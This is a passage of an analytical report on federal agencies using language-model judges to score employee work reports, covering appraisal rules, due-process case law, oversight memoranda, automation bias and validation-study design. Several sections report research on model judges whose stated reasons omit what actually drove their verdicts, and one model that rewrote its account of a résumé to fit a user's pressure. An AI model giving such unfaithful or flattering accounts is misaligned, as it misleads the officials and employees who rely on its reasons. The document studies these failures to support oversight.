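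The panel's members may know many of the employees only from documents. This makes the self-assessments more important, and a language model would be an obvious tool for summarising or ranking them. OPM's guidance doesn't propose this, but if an agency did it, the concerns about polished writing and omitted work would apply to ratings that affect bonuses, removals and reductions in force.

Ending compulsory review also removes a check on mistakes. OPM says the review added complexity and delayed action. The unions reply that only about 0.1% of employees get the lowest rating, so reviewing those cases can't take much effort. That would be around 2,000 reviews a year in a workforce of two million. Agencies may keep the review voluntarily, and an employee whose performance is unacceptable still gets a formal chance to improve before removal.

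Grievances end more gradually. In *Collective Bargaining Guidance Concerning the Final Rule on Performance Appraisal*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies that if an existing union contract allows grievances, they should honour it until it expires. A contract that rolls over counts as a new one, so the protection ends at rollover, even for grievances already under way. Employees may still be able to request an informal reconsideration, and they keep the right to complain of discrimination. But an employee who thinks a model misread a self-assessment may no longer be able to take the dispute to an independent arbitrator.

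### The suitability rule and the unions' suit

The suit the unions filed in California on 24 August 2026 also challenges a "suitability" rule that took effect on 30 July. Suitability checks traditionally assessed whether someone's character and past conduct made them fit to enter federal service. OPM can now also use them to remove current employees for misconduct on the job. After OPM decides to remove someone, the agency has five business days to do it. The employee has no right to an oral reply and can appeal only to OPM itself.

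OPM estimates that half of all removal actions will move from Chapter 75 to this procedure. It argues that the government could bar an applicant for past misconduct more easily than it could remove an employee for the same behaviour, and calls this illogical. It also cites a survey in which only 41% of supervisors were confident they could remove an employee for serious misconduct. The unions answer that Congress deliberately gave employees more protection than applicants, and that the survey doesn't show that Chapter 75 caused the supervisors' doubts.

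Suitability concerns conduct rather than performance, so a low score on a work report shouldn't lead to a suitability case. But if a model judge found that a report claimed three inspections when the log showed two, an official might open one, treating the difference as dishonesty rather than a slip or a late entry in the log. The employee would then have fewer chances to explain than in an ordinary removal.

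The plaintiffs are asking the court to set aside both the suitability rule and the appraisal rule. The suit was still pending in September, when The Daily Signal covered it in *Government Employees Fight Trump’s Reforms From Within the Executive Branch*, and later news coverage mentions no ruling. Both rules therefore remain in effect unless a court blocks them or OPM withdraws them.

### Employees with little process to invoke

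Some employees can't use most of the protections described above. The largest change is Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff in jobs that influence policy. The rule that created it took effect on 9 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026) reports that it could cover tens of thousands of people. Employees in this category are employed at will, and Chapter 43 and Chapter 75 procedures don't apply to their removal.

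OPM justifies the rule by saying that supervisors find it very hard to remove people who perform badly, misbehave or obstruct the president's policies. About 94% of the comments it received on the proposal opposed it and 5% supported it, though these figures don't measure the views of the public or the workforce as a whole. The rule requires agencies to have internal policies against prohibited practices such as political favouritism, but an employee can't appeal a removal to the MSPB.

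The constitutional question is harder for employees who already had tenure when the government moved their posts into the category, because *Roth* ties the protected interest to existing law and the government has changed the rules that created theirs. In 1954, a federal appeals court held in *Roth v. Brownell*, an unrelated case, that agencies had to follow removal procedures before taking an employee's post out of the competitive service. OPM says that in 1978 Congress repealed the wording that decision relied on. The unions and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit, are challenging the rule in PEER's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed five days before the rule took effect.

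Probationary employees have even less legal protection. According to OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, only four groups may appeal under the procedure that began on 2 September, and they must appeal to OPM. They can allege discrimination over party politics or marital status, or a failure to follow the procedure for dismissals based on something that happened before they were hired. They can't appeal on the ground that the agency misjudged their work. The employee has the burden of proof and can't use discovery to get documents from the agency.

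An agency must send OPM every document it considered and certify that the record is complete. If officials considered a model's score, the record should include it. But a probationer whose only complaint is that the score was wrong has no ground for an appeal.

In a reduction in force, an agency can also dismiss probationers, political appointees and temporary staff on appointments of a year or less without ranking them against other employees. All of these employees keep some rights, including protection from unlawful discrimination. Under *Roth*, a dismissal that damages someone's good name can also entitle them to a hearing, but courts have usually required a more serious accusation than poor performance, such as dishonesty.

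These gaps matter because a new employee has especially few reports for a model to judge. An agency could dismiss a probationary employee over an unreliable score and face almost no legal review of whether the score was right.

### Matching the requirements to a model's output

A model can help an agency prepare a case under several of these requirements. The table assumes that the agency has saved the prompt, the source text and every answer.

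| Legal requirement | What a model's output can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of specific charges | A draft that lists possible failures and the passages behind them | Confirmation that the failures happened, and an official who makes the charge |
| Explanation of the evidence | The score and the passages quoted in support | The facts about the work, since the model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached the score |
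| Chance to reply | A summary of the employee's reply | An official who reads the reply and has the power to change the outcome |
| Acceptable risk of error (*Mathews*) | Nothing from a single score | Error rates from a validation study, and safeguards that catch mistakes |
| Objective standards (Chapter 43) | A comparison of the report with each written standard | Standards that the employee knew in advance, and a check of the work's quality |
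| Chance to improve (Chapter 43) | Draft feedback and a list of tasks reported | Time, assistance and a fair review of the later work |
| Substantial evidence or preponderance | Suggestions of which records to check | The records themselves, and witnesses who saw the work |
| Douglas factors (Chapter 75) | A list of possibly similar cases | A reasoned choice of penalty for this employee |
| Reason for a reduction in force | A summary of the duties that employees report | Evidence on workload, funding and what the agency would lose |
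| Retention order in a reduction in force | Nothing that a spreadsheet can't calculate from the ratings | Ratings that are themselves accurate, and correct service records |
| No new and material information hidden from the employee (*Stone*) | A copy of the score to attach to the notice | Disclosure before the decision, with time to respond |

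## When an employee contests the score and an official signs the decision

An employee who receives a language model's score with a notice of removal has to show that the score is wrong, and the official who signs the decision has to judge how much weight to give it. The closest court cases concern American teachers whose employers rated them with a statistical formula called a value-added model. The formula compares how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests with how much other students improved, and attributes the difference to the teacher.

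### Teachers who challenged their scores

Houston's school district used value-added scores from 2011 to 2015. A private company, SAS, calculated them with software it kept secret. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and a result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective based on their scores, but only 20% to 25% of them left each year.

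The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let their procedural due process claim go ahead because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS wouldn't reveal its software even to the district, and the district didn't audit the results. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores despite having far more access than any teacher would get. The district wouldn't promptly correct a mistake if it found one, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone and other teachers' scores might change.

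Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. FAA*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court held that they were denied due process because their urine samples no longer existed and couldn't be retested. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger argument in one respect, since a drug test detects a physical substance, while experts still disagreed about how to measure a teacher's effectiveness. The district replied that a score was only "one factor" a hearing officer might consider. Given the district's goal of removing 85% of low scorers, Smith wrote, "it beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score.

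The teachers lost their substantive due process claim that the scores had no rational connection to employing effective teachers. Smith accepted their criticisms of the scores for the sake of argument but still ruled against them, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" that bring only marginal results. One of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection.

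Smith separated the question of whether a score was calculated correctly from whether it was valid. The teachers' procedural claim required only that a calculation error could go undetected, but their substantive claim failed despite serious doubts about validity. A language model whose scores have weak validity might therefore survive a similar constitutional challenge if employees could check those scores. It would still have to meet stricter requirements in employment law, such as Chapter 43's objective standards.

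The ruling allowed the procedural claim to continue but didn't resolve it. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the parties to the lawsuit settled in October 2017. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the system. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

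The other case concerned Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island. Her score fell from 14 out of 20 in 2012–13 to 1 out of 20 the next year, a rating of "ineffective". In the first year, 69% of her students met the state's English standard and 69% met the mathematics standard. In the second, 61% met the English standard and 72% met the mathematics standard, compared with a state average of 31%. New York had no procedure for appealing the score, so she went to court.

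In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Acting Justice Roger McDonough of the Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court despite its name, set the rating aside as arbitrary and capricious. The state had a reasonable answer to the figures about standards, since its model measured students' improvement and not their level. By that measure, 26 of Lederman's 32 students had done worse than similar students elsewhere. But students who already scored near the top had little room to improve. One student who missed only two of 66 questions earned Lederman a growth score of 27 out of 100.

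McDonough also cited the small size of her class, the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1, and evidence of bias against teachers whose students were far above or below average. He found it most telling that the state had fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance, so it would have rated 7% of teachers ineffective even if every student in New York had improved dramatically.

The decision removed one rating from the record of a teacher who had not lost her job or any pay. McDonough declined to rule on the model as a whole because the state had since created an appeal procedure and suspended the scores' use in employment decisions for four years. The decision came from a state trial court applying state law, so it doesn't bind federal agencies. But its reasoning would help a federal employee whose score dropped sharply after a model update, or who got a low score because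 a fixed share of employees had to.

An agency using a language model could avoid Houston's secrecy more easily, by giving the employee the prompt, the model's version and the text the model read, and letting the employee run the model again. But a rerun would settle less than it would have in Houston. SAS's formula had one correct result for a given set of data, so someone with the code and the data could have found a typing error or a bug. No such formula establishes that the dam engineer's five bullets deserve a 2. Another 2 from the rerun would show the engineer that the model is repeatable, and a 4 would be evidence like Lederman's unexplained fall.

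### Whether a model's reasons explain its verdict

Unlike SAS's formula, a language model can give reasons in plain English. If it says that the engineer's work shows "limited initiative", the engineer can reply with examples of initiative, but they won't help if something else caused the low score. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the verdict. They usually test this with the same kind of paired texts that reveal bias, and check whether the model's reasons mention the detail that differs between the two.

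In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts in 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On the factual answers, the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first text changed by 30 percentage points after the swap. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of the reasons it gave. Two open models mentioned them in about half of their reasons on the factual answers, but the dates still shifted their choices by more than 30 points.

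*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which the model also gave reasons that left out the labels, which here described the author. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were reversed. Its reasons cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

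These are older models, and the test is a little unfair because a date of 1950 can be a sensible reason to doubt a factual answer, and a model asked for a brief justification has to leave something out. But an employee would need to know about this kind of influence. If a model marked down the engineer's report because of the two days' leave but wrote about initiative in its justification, the engineer would respond to the wrong reason.

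Decisions about people show smaller effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They looked for details that changed a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, the details they found moved acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned membership of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

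The models often cited the details that influenced them, and Arcuschin and colleagues excluded those cases. They also ran each version of an application only once, so some decisions probably changed at random, and in those cases the model had no influence to mention. A third of the effects they reported had confidence intervals that included zero. The study is good evidence that models leave some influences unmentioned, but it doesn't show that most of their explanations are false.

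Other research supports a more favourable view of models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one answer helped predict its answer to a related question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the tester planted. People's explanations aren't perfect either. In an experiment described in *Judge AI* (2026), three human judges reversed a conviction although their own written reasons pointed towards upholding it.

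An official would have noticed those three errors by reading the reasons. A model judge's errors are harder to find that way, because its reasons usually fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read models' reasons for incorrect verdicts and tried to infer the verdict from them. They arrived at the model's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and at the right one in 2%. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a user persuaded a model to shortlist a candidate it had rejected, and the model changed its account of the same résumé to match.

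Better prompts can help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models record evidence with quotations, then locked those notes before the models scored and ranked two summaries. This made the rankings and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels, which supports the earlier prompt's rule that the model must quote the report before giving a verdict. An agency can't rely on vendors to have checked for the remaining problems, since *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

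Even a true reason may not help the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing failed because the family's assets were over the limit and also because the family owned a suitable home. A model gave only the first reason. If the family spent the money and reapplied, the housing authority would still refuse it because of the home.

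Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including benefit and housing rules. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. Among explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% failed. The best commercial models passed on 92% to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons, and asking for every applicable rule helped most of the weaker models. An employee with limited time to improve could lose the job because of an incomplete explanation. The engineer might spend the whole period getting memos in on time and then learn that the agency also objected to the inspection records.

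Arunkumar could calculate what would reverse a refusal because the rules were exact. A model judge has no such rules, so the engineer would have to change the report and run the model again. Suppose the judge flags the original report in 14 of 20 runs, but in only 5 of 20 when just the line about leave is removed. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the line probably affected the verdict, whatever reasons the model gave. An agency that wants employees to be able to contest scores should therefore give them access to the model as well as a copy of its reasons.

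### The federal rules for high-impact AI

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, gives agencies duties that apply before anyone contests a score. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. It presumes AI is high-impact when agencies use it for performance management, pay, promotion or termination, or even just to recommend discipline. Human oversight doesn't exempt a system.

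An agency must adopt seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The right-hand column applies them to a model judge, which OMB doesn't discuss.

| Minimum practice | What it could mean for a model judge |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Running the judge on work reports for which experts have established the right verdicts |
| Impact assessment | Documenting its purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on civil rights, with a review by someone who didn't develop it |
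| Ongoing monitoring | Rescoring a fixed set of reports regularly and after every model update |
| Training for operators | Teaching supervisors what a score can't show |
| Human oversight and accountability | Naming officials who have the time and power to overrule it |
| Remedies or appeals | Giving an employee a prompt human review of a contested score |
| Feedback from users and the public | Asking supervisors and employees about errors and acting on what they report |

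Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. But the memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out. A pilot that scored employees without their knowledge would be hard to fit into that exemption.

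The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. An employee could point to a missing test as evidence that a score was unreliable, but probably couldn't sue an agency only for skipping the test.

### OPM's reading of "principal basis"

An agency can avoid all seven practices by showing that its AI isn't a principal basis for any decision. In the August 2026 memo on hiring, Kupor explains that OPM generally doesn't consider AI output a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM does consider it one if officials "ratify AI outputs" without reviewing the underlying record, even if a formal review step exists. It also does so if an official rejects an applicant by restating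 the AI's rationale without checking it against the application.

OPM is stricter about scores. An official must be able to trace each one to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If nobody can, OPM would probably count the score as a principal basis for the decision, even if an official has signed off on it.

The memo is meant to encourage agencies to use AI. FedScoop's *OPM wants more AI use in federal hiring* reports that OPM was trying to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM has a fair point that testing requirements can delay useful tools. The memo gives OPM's views, not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

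OPM's memo addresses only hiring, so applying it to dismissal is an inference. The main difference is in the underlying record. An official who screens applicants can compare the AI's summary with the résumés and certificates that the agency requires. An official who rereads the engineer's five bullets has reviewed what the model read, but not the engineer's work. To meet OPM's standard in a dismissal, the official would need the inspection logs, the memo on seepage and probably someone who knows dams.

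A score of 2 out of 5 for initiative would fail OPM's test for scores because nobody could trace how the model got from the bullets to the number. A label such as "mission-critical" would also fail unless the agency had adopted a plan that defined it. A list that pairs each written standard with the quoted words that meet it could pass. But if the official dismissed the engineer because a task was missing from the list, without checking whether the engineer had done it, the model's output would still be the principal basis for the dismissal.

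OPM's reading also leaves a gap. Suppose a model flags 100 employees and officials investigate only them. The case file might soundly justify each dismissal, so the model wouldn't be its principal basis. But the model would still have determined who was investigated, and if its flags were biased, officials would discover some groups' mistakes more often than others'.

The exemption also depends on officials reviewing cases independently, which agencies may simply assume. If they do, OPM's approach spares agencies some needless work, but if they mostly follow the model, agencies will have skipped the tests where they were most necessary. The NEH chair's name on DOGE's grant letters showed that a signature is not proof of independent review.

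### How often people check a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. The best-known study of it in government, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants weren't more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants didn't show that pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful.

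This is evidence against the idea that officials defer more to computers than to human experts. It doesn't show that they check recommendations properly, because people may also follow human experts too readily.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An official who can approve a dismissal with one click but must write two pages to reject it would face a similar incentive, though with much more at stake for the employee.

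Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, and all four of those tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with little reason to care about the answer, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did familiar tasks. An experienced supervisor who knows the engineer may therefore check a score fairly well. A panel member who has never met the engineer and has 200 files to read is in a worse position, especially since people skip checks more often under a heavy mental load, according to research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

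People's use of a tool can also change over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a new risk assessment tool and later drifted back towards their old habits. A trial lasting a few weeks could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a model's scores would influence officials a year later.

Showing officials the model's reasons may not make them more careful. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An official can easily check a quoted bullet shown next to the matching inspection record, but not a fluent paragraph about initiative. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance, and an agency could do this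 simply by hiding the score until the official has recorded a provisional decision.

Replacing the human reviewer with another model would not remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change a model judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Measures that suppressed this effect could also stop the judge from accepting helpful corrections.

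### Auditing the reviewers

Since these findings vary so much with the task and the people, an agency should measure what its own officials do. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it means little without an estimate of how many recommendations are wrong.

The judge in the earlier example flagged 6,700 employees, of whom 4,900 did adequate work. If officials overrode 5% of the flags, they would clear 335 people, so at least 4,565 adequate employees would remain flagged. Officials who caught 90% of the wrongful flags and confirmed every other flag would override about 66% of the total. If the judge were much more accurate, a 5% override rate might be about right.

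The length of time an official keeps a case file open can show that the official didn't read it in full. At 250 words a minute, a 12,000-word file takes 48 minutes to read. If the software shows that officials typically opened such files for 90 seconds, they can't have read them in full. A long time is much weaker evidence that an official did read the file, because the official may have left it open over lunch, or deliberately if they knew the software was timing them.

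Planted errors provide the most direct evidence of whether officials catch wrong recommendations. A tester takes old cases in which experts have established that the employee's work was adequate, removes the names, attaches a recommendation to dismiss and mixes them with the real files. The tester must also include cases with correct recommendations, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Officials should know that the agency runs such tests but not which files are tests, and the tester must withdraw those files before anyone acts on them.

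If officials catch 10 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%. In the example, a 25% rate would leave 3,675 wrongful flags. If officials also mistakenly cleared 5% of the unacceptable performers, 1,710 correct flags would remain. An official would have signed every remaining flag, but only 32% of them would be correct, up from 27% before review.

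An agency can also measure the model's influence by giving some officials the file with its recommendation and others the same file without it. If 45% of officials who see the recommendation favour dismissal, compared with 20% of those who don't, the recommendation has raised support for dismissal by 25 percentage points. That would be strong evidence against a claim that the officials reached the decision independently. OPM asks agencies to document what actually justifies a decision, and they would learn more about that from this experiment than from a signed statement that a review took place.

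### European law on the same question

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public employers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a dismissal. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

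A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *SCHUFA*, made it harder for an employer to escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official sign each one. A lender had refused a loan to a person scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

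This resembles OPM's distinction between independent review and ratification, but the consequences differ. A US agency whose officials merely ratify a score must carry out the minimum practices, but its employees probably can't enforce them. A European employer in that position would need one of Article 22's exceptions, and an employee could complain to a data protection authority or go to court. *SCHUFA* concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it is less certain how the Court would treat a score and a signature within a single agency.

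In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. In Houston, Smith had let SAS keep its trade secrets and said that the remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

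The Court's phrase "actually applied" is a problem for language models, because the reason a model generates may not describe how it reached its verdict. Rerunning the model on changed versions of the report would come closer to what the Court described.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to decide promotions or terminations, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Some systems that only prepare for a human decision are exempt, but not if they profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes assessing someone's performance at work, so a model that scored employees' reports would almost certainly be high-risk.

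Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Employers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before using such a system on them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a European agency that dismissed someone on a model's score today could face a challenge under it.

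## What a validation study would have to show

Federal policy requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they deploy it, but it doesn't set how many mistakes a model may make when it judges employees. An agency would have to run its own study and choose its own pass marks.

The table gives possible marks for a judge that flags employees for a supervisor to review. These marks are value judgments. For example, setting the highest acceptable rate of wrongful flags at 1% means accepting up to 980 of them in an agency with 98,000 adequate employees, and no data about the model can show that this is acceptable. The study therefore has to include reasons for each mark. The agency should publish the marks and reasons before it sees any results, so that it can't pick marks it already knows the judge meets.

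| Step | Measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the use and the decision it feeds | Whether outsiders who read the plan can tell what would follow from a verdict | The same answer from all of them on 20 invented cases |
| Freeze the model, prompt and threshold | Kappa between identical runs, and what happens to answers the software can't read | Kappa of at least 0.9, and a person checks every unreadable answer |
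| Draw the reports | Number of adequate employees in each occupation, grade band and group | At least 300 wherever the agency makes a separate claim |
| Have experts judge the full work file | Agreement among experts who read the same file separately | Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.7 |
| Run the judge in parallel, with no effect on anyone | Number of decision-makers who saw a verdict | None |
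| Compare it with supervisors and a simple rule | Wrongful flags when all three methods flag the same number of people | Fewer than either, by more than chance would explain |
| Retest after any change | Changed verdicts on a fixed set of reports, then error rates in a new sample | No more changes than between identical runs, or a new sample that meets the original marks |

### From the plan to the experts' verdicts

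The plan has to state what the model's output is taken to mean and what the agency will do in response. For example, a flag could mean that an employee's files probably show unacceptable work on at least one written standard, and the supervisor would then spend an hour checking them. If the agency later used the same flags to draw up a dismissal list, the study would not cover that use.

Freezing the judge includes freezing the software around it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight model judges, examines whether the software could read each answer and how it handled the ones it couldn't. If the software recorded every unreadable answer as "no evidence of work", an employee could be flagged because the judge's answer was missing a bracket.

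A good result might also depend on one lucky wording of the prompt. A 2026 proposal is to report a judge's results over a set of independently written prompts instead of a single template the tester chose. For example, five specialists could each write instructions from the same plan without seeing the others' versions. The agency would deploy only one of the five but report the results for all of them. If the judge flagged 2% of staff with one prompt and 9% with another, its verdicts would depend too much on who wrote the instructions.

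The agency should choose its prompt on one set of reports and test it on another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 models as substitutes for human raters on 20 datasets. With one standard prompting technique, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five techniques for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%. Some of that gain is probably real, but trying five techniques also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

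The agency draws the test sample at random within each occupation, grade band and group. The sample should include people who took leave, did classified work or write badly, since a judge is most likely to misread their reports.

Three experts in the occupation then read each employee's full work file separately, without seeing the model's verdict or the supervisor's rating. For the dam engineer, the file would include inspection logs, photographs and the seepage memo, and the experts might re-inspect a gate. If the experts can't agree, the study has no reference standard. Omar and colleagues recommend their test when human agreement is at least 0.2. That level of agreement may be enough for labelling data, but it is far too low for deciding whether an agency wrongly flagged someone.

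Their test can help to show whether the judge does as well as another expert would. It measures the agreement among the experts, replaces one randomly chosen verdict on each file with the model's, and measures the agreement again. A computer repeats this on many random resamples of the files. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them, the replacement costs less agreement than an allowance. At the default setting,

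allowance = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the experts)

If the experts' agreement is 0.7, the allowance is 0.03, so agreement could fall to about 0.67. If the experts' agreement is only 0.4, the allowance doubles to 0.06. A larger allowance makes sense for subjective labelling tasks, but an agency may want to be stricter where experts find the work hard to judge.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for validation. But if 2% of employees were unacceptable performers, a random sample of 100 would include only about two of them, and would have a 13% chance of including none. Passing on such a sample would be decent evidence that the judge rates ordinary employees as experts do, but weak evidence that it flags unacceptable performers correctly.

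An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each human rater and accepts it if it wins against at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. The method requires the same raters for every item, which would be impractical across occupations because few people are experts on both dams and disability claims.

### The silent trial and the comparisons

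The judge scores reports as they arrive, for perhaps six months, while the agency runs its appraisals as usual. Nobody who rates, promotes or dismisses staff may see the scores, because a supervisor who saw them might adjust ratings to match, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. The agency needs a separate rule for emergencies, so that experts who find a crack in a gate report it without disclosing anyone's score.

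A silent trial can't show how employees would write if they could lose their jobs over a low score. The agency could get some idea by paying volunteers to raise their scores as far as possible without changing the facts. If their scores rose a lot, the trial's error rates would probably not hold once scores had consequences.

Supervisors should answer the same question as the language model, on a confidential form that doesn't affect pay. Their official ratings are a poor substitute because OPM caps high ratings, so a 3 may mean only that the office had used up its 4s.

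The simple rule could be to flag everyone whose recorded output was less than half the office's median for three months, or even the employees who wrote the shortest reports. If the rule does as well as the language model, the agency should use the rule, because employees can check it with a calculator. Every method in this comparison has to flag the same number of people, because otherwise a method could score best by flagging almost nobody.

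After a change to the model, prompt, threshold or software, the agency can rescore a fixed set of reports to see whether the verdicts have changed, but this doesn't test whether they have improved. If more verdicts change than would change between identical runs, the agency has to ask the experts to judge a new sample.

### How many employees the study needs

Suppose the judge flags none of the *n* adequate employees in the study. Its true rate of wrongful flags, *r*, could still be above zero, since a judge that rarely makes mistakes may get through a small study without making one. The chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

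(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a study finds no wrongful flags among 300 adequate employees, the agency can claim with 95% confidence that the wrongful-flag rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs a study of 3,000 adequate employees with no wrongful flags. With n employees and no wrongful flags, the upper bound is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln(0.05).

Even one or two mistakes weaken the claim considerably.

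| Wrongful flags found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Upper bound with 3,000 cases | Cases needed to claim 1% | Cases needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 630 | 6,300 |

A study with 300 cases would fail many judges whose true rate of wrongful flags is below the limit. A judge with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would make no wrongful flags in 300 cases only 22% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the agency could accept up to 12 wrongful flags and still claim a rate below 1%. The same judge would then pass about 79% of the time.

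The bound covers only the population the agency sampled. If 30 of the 300 employees were nurses, the study would support only a claim that the wrongful flag rate for nurses is below about 10%. If an agency tested all 140 of its dam safety engineers and found no wrongful flags, it could still claim only a rate below about 2%. The formula also requires independent cases, so ten reports by one engineer don't count as ten.

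An employee can belong to several groups at once, so the study needs fewer people in total. But the more groups the agency makes claims about, the more likely the judge is to pass in at least one of them by luck. If the judge's true rate of wrongful flags were 1% in each of ten separate groups of 300, there would be a 40% chance that at least one group had no wrongful flags. To be 95% confident in all ten claims together, the agency would need about 530 adequate employees in each group, again with no wrongful flags.

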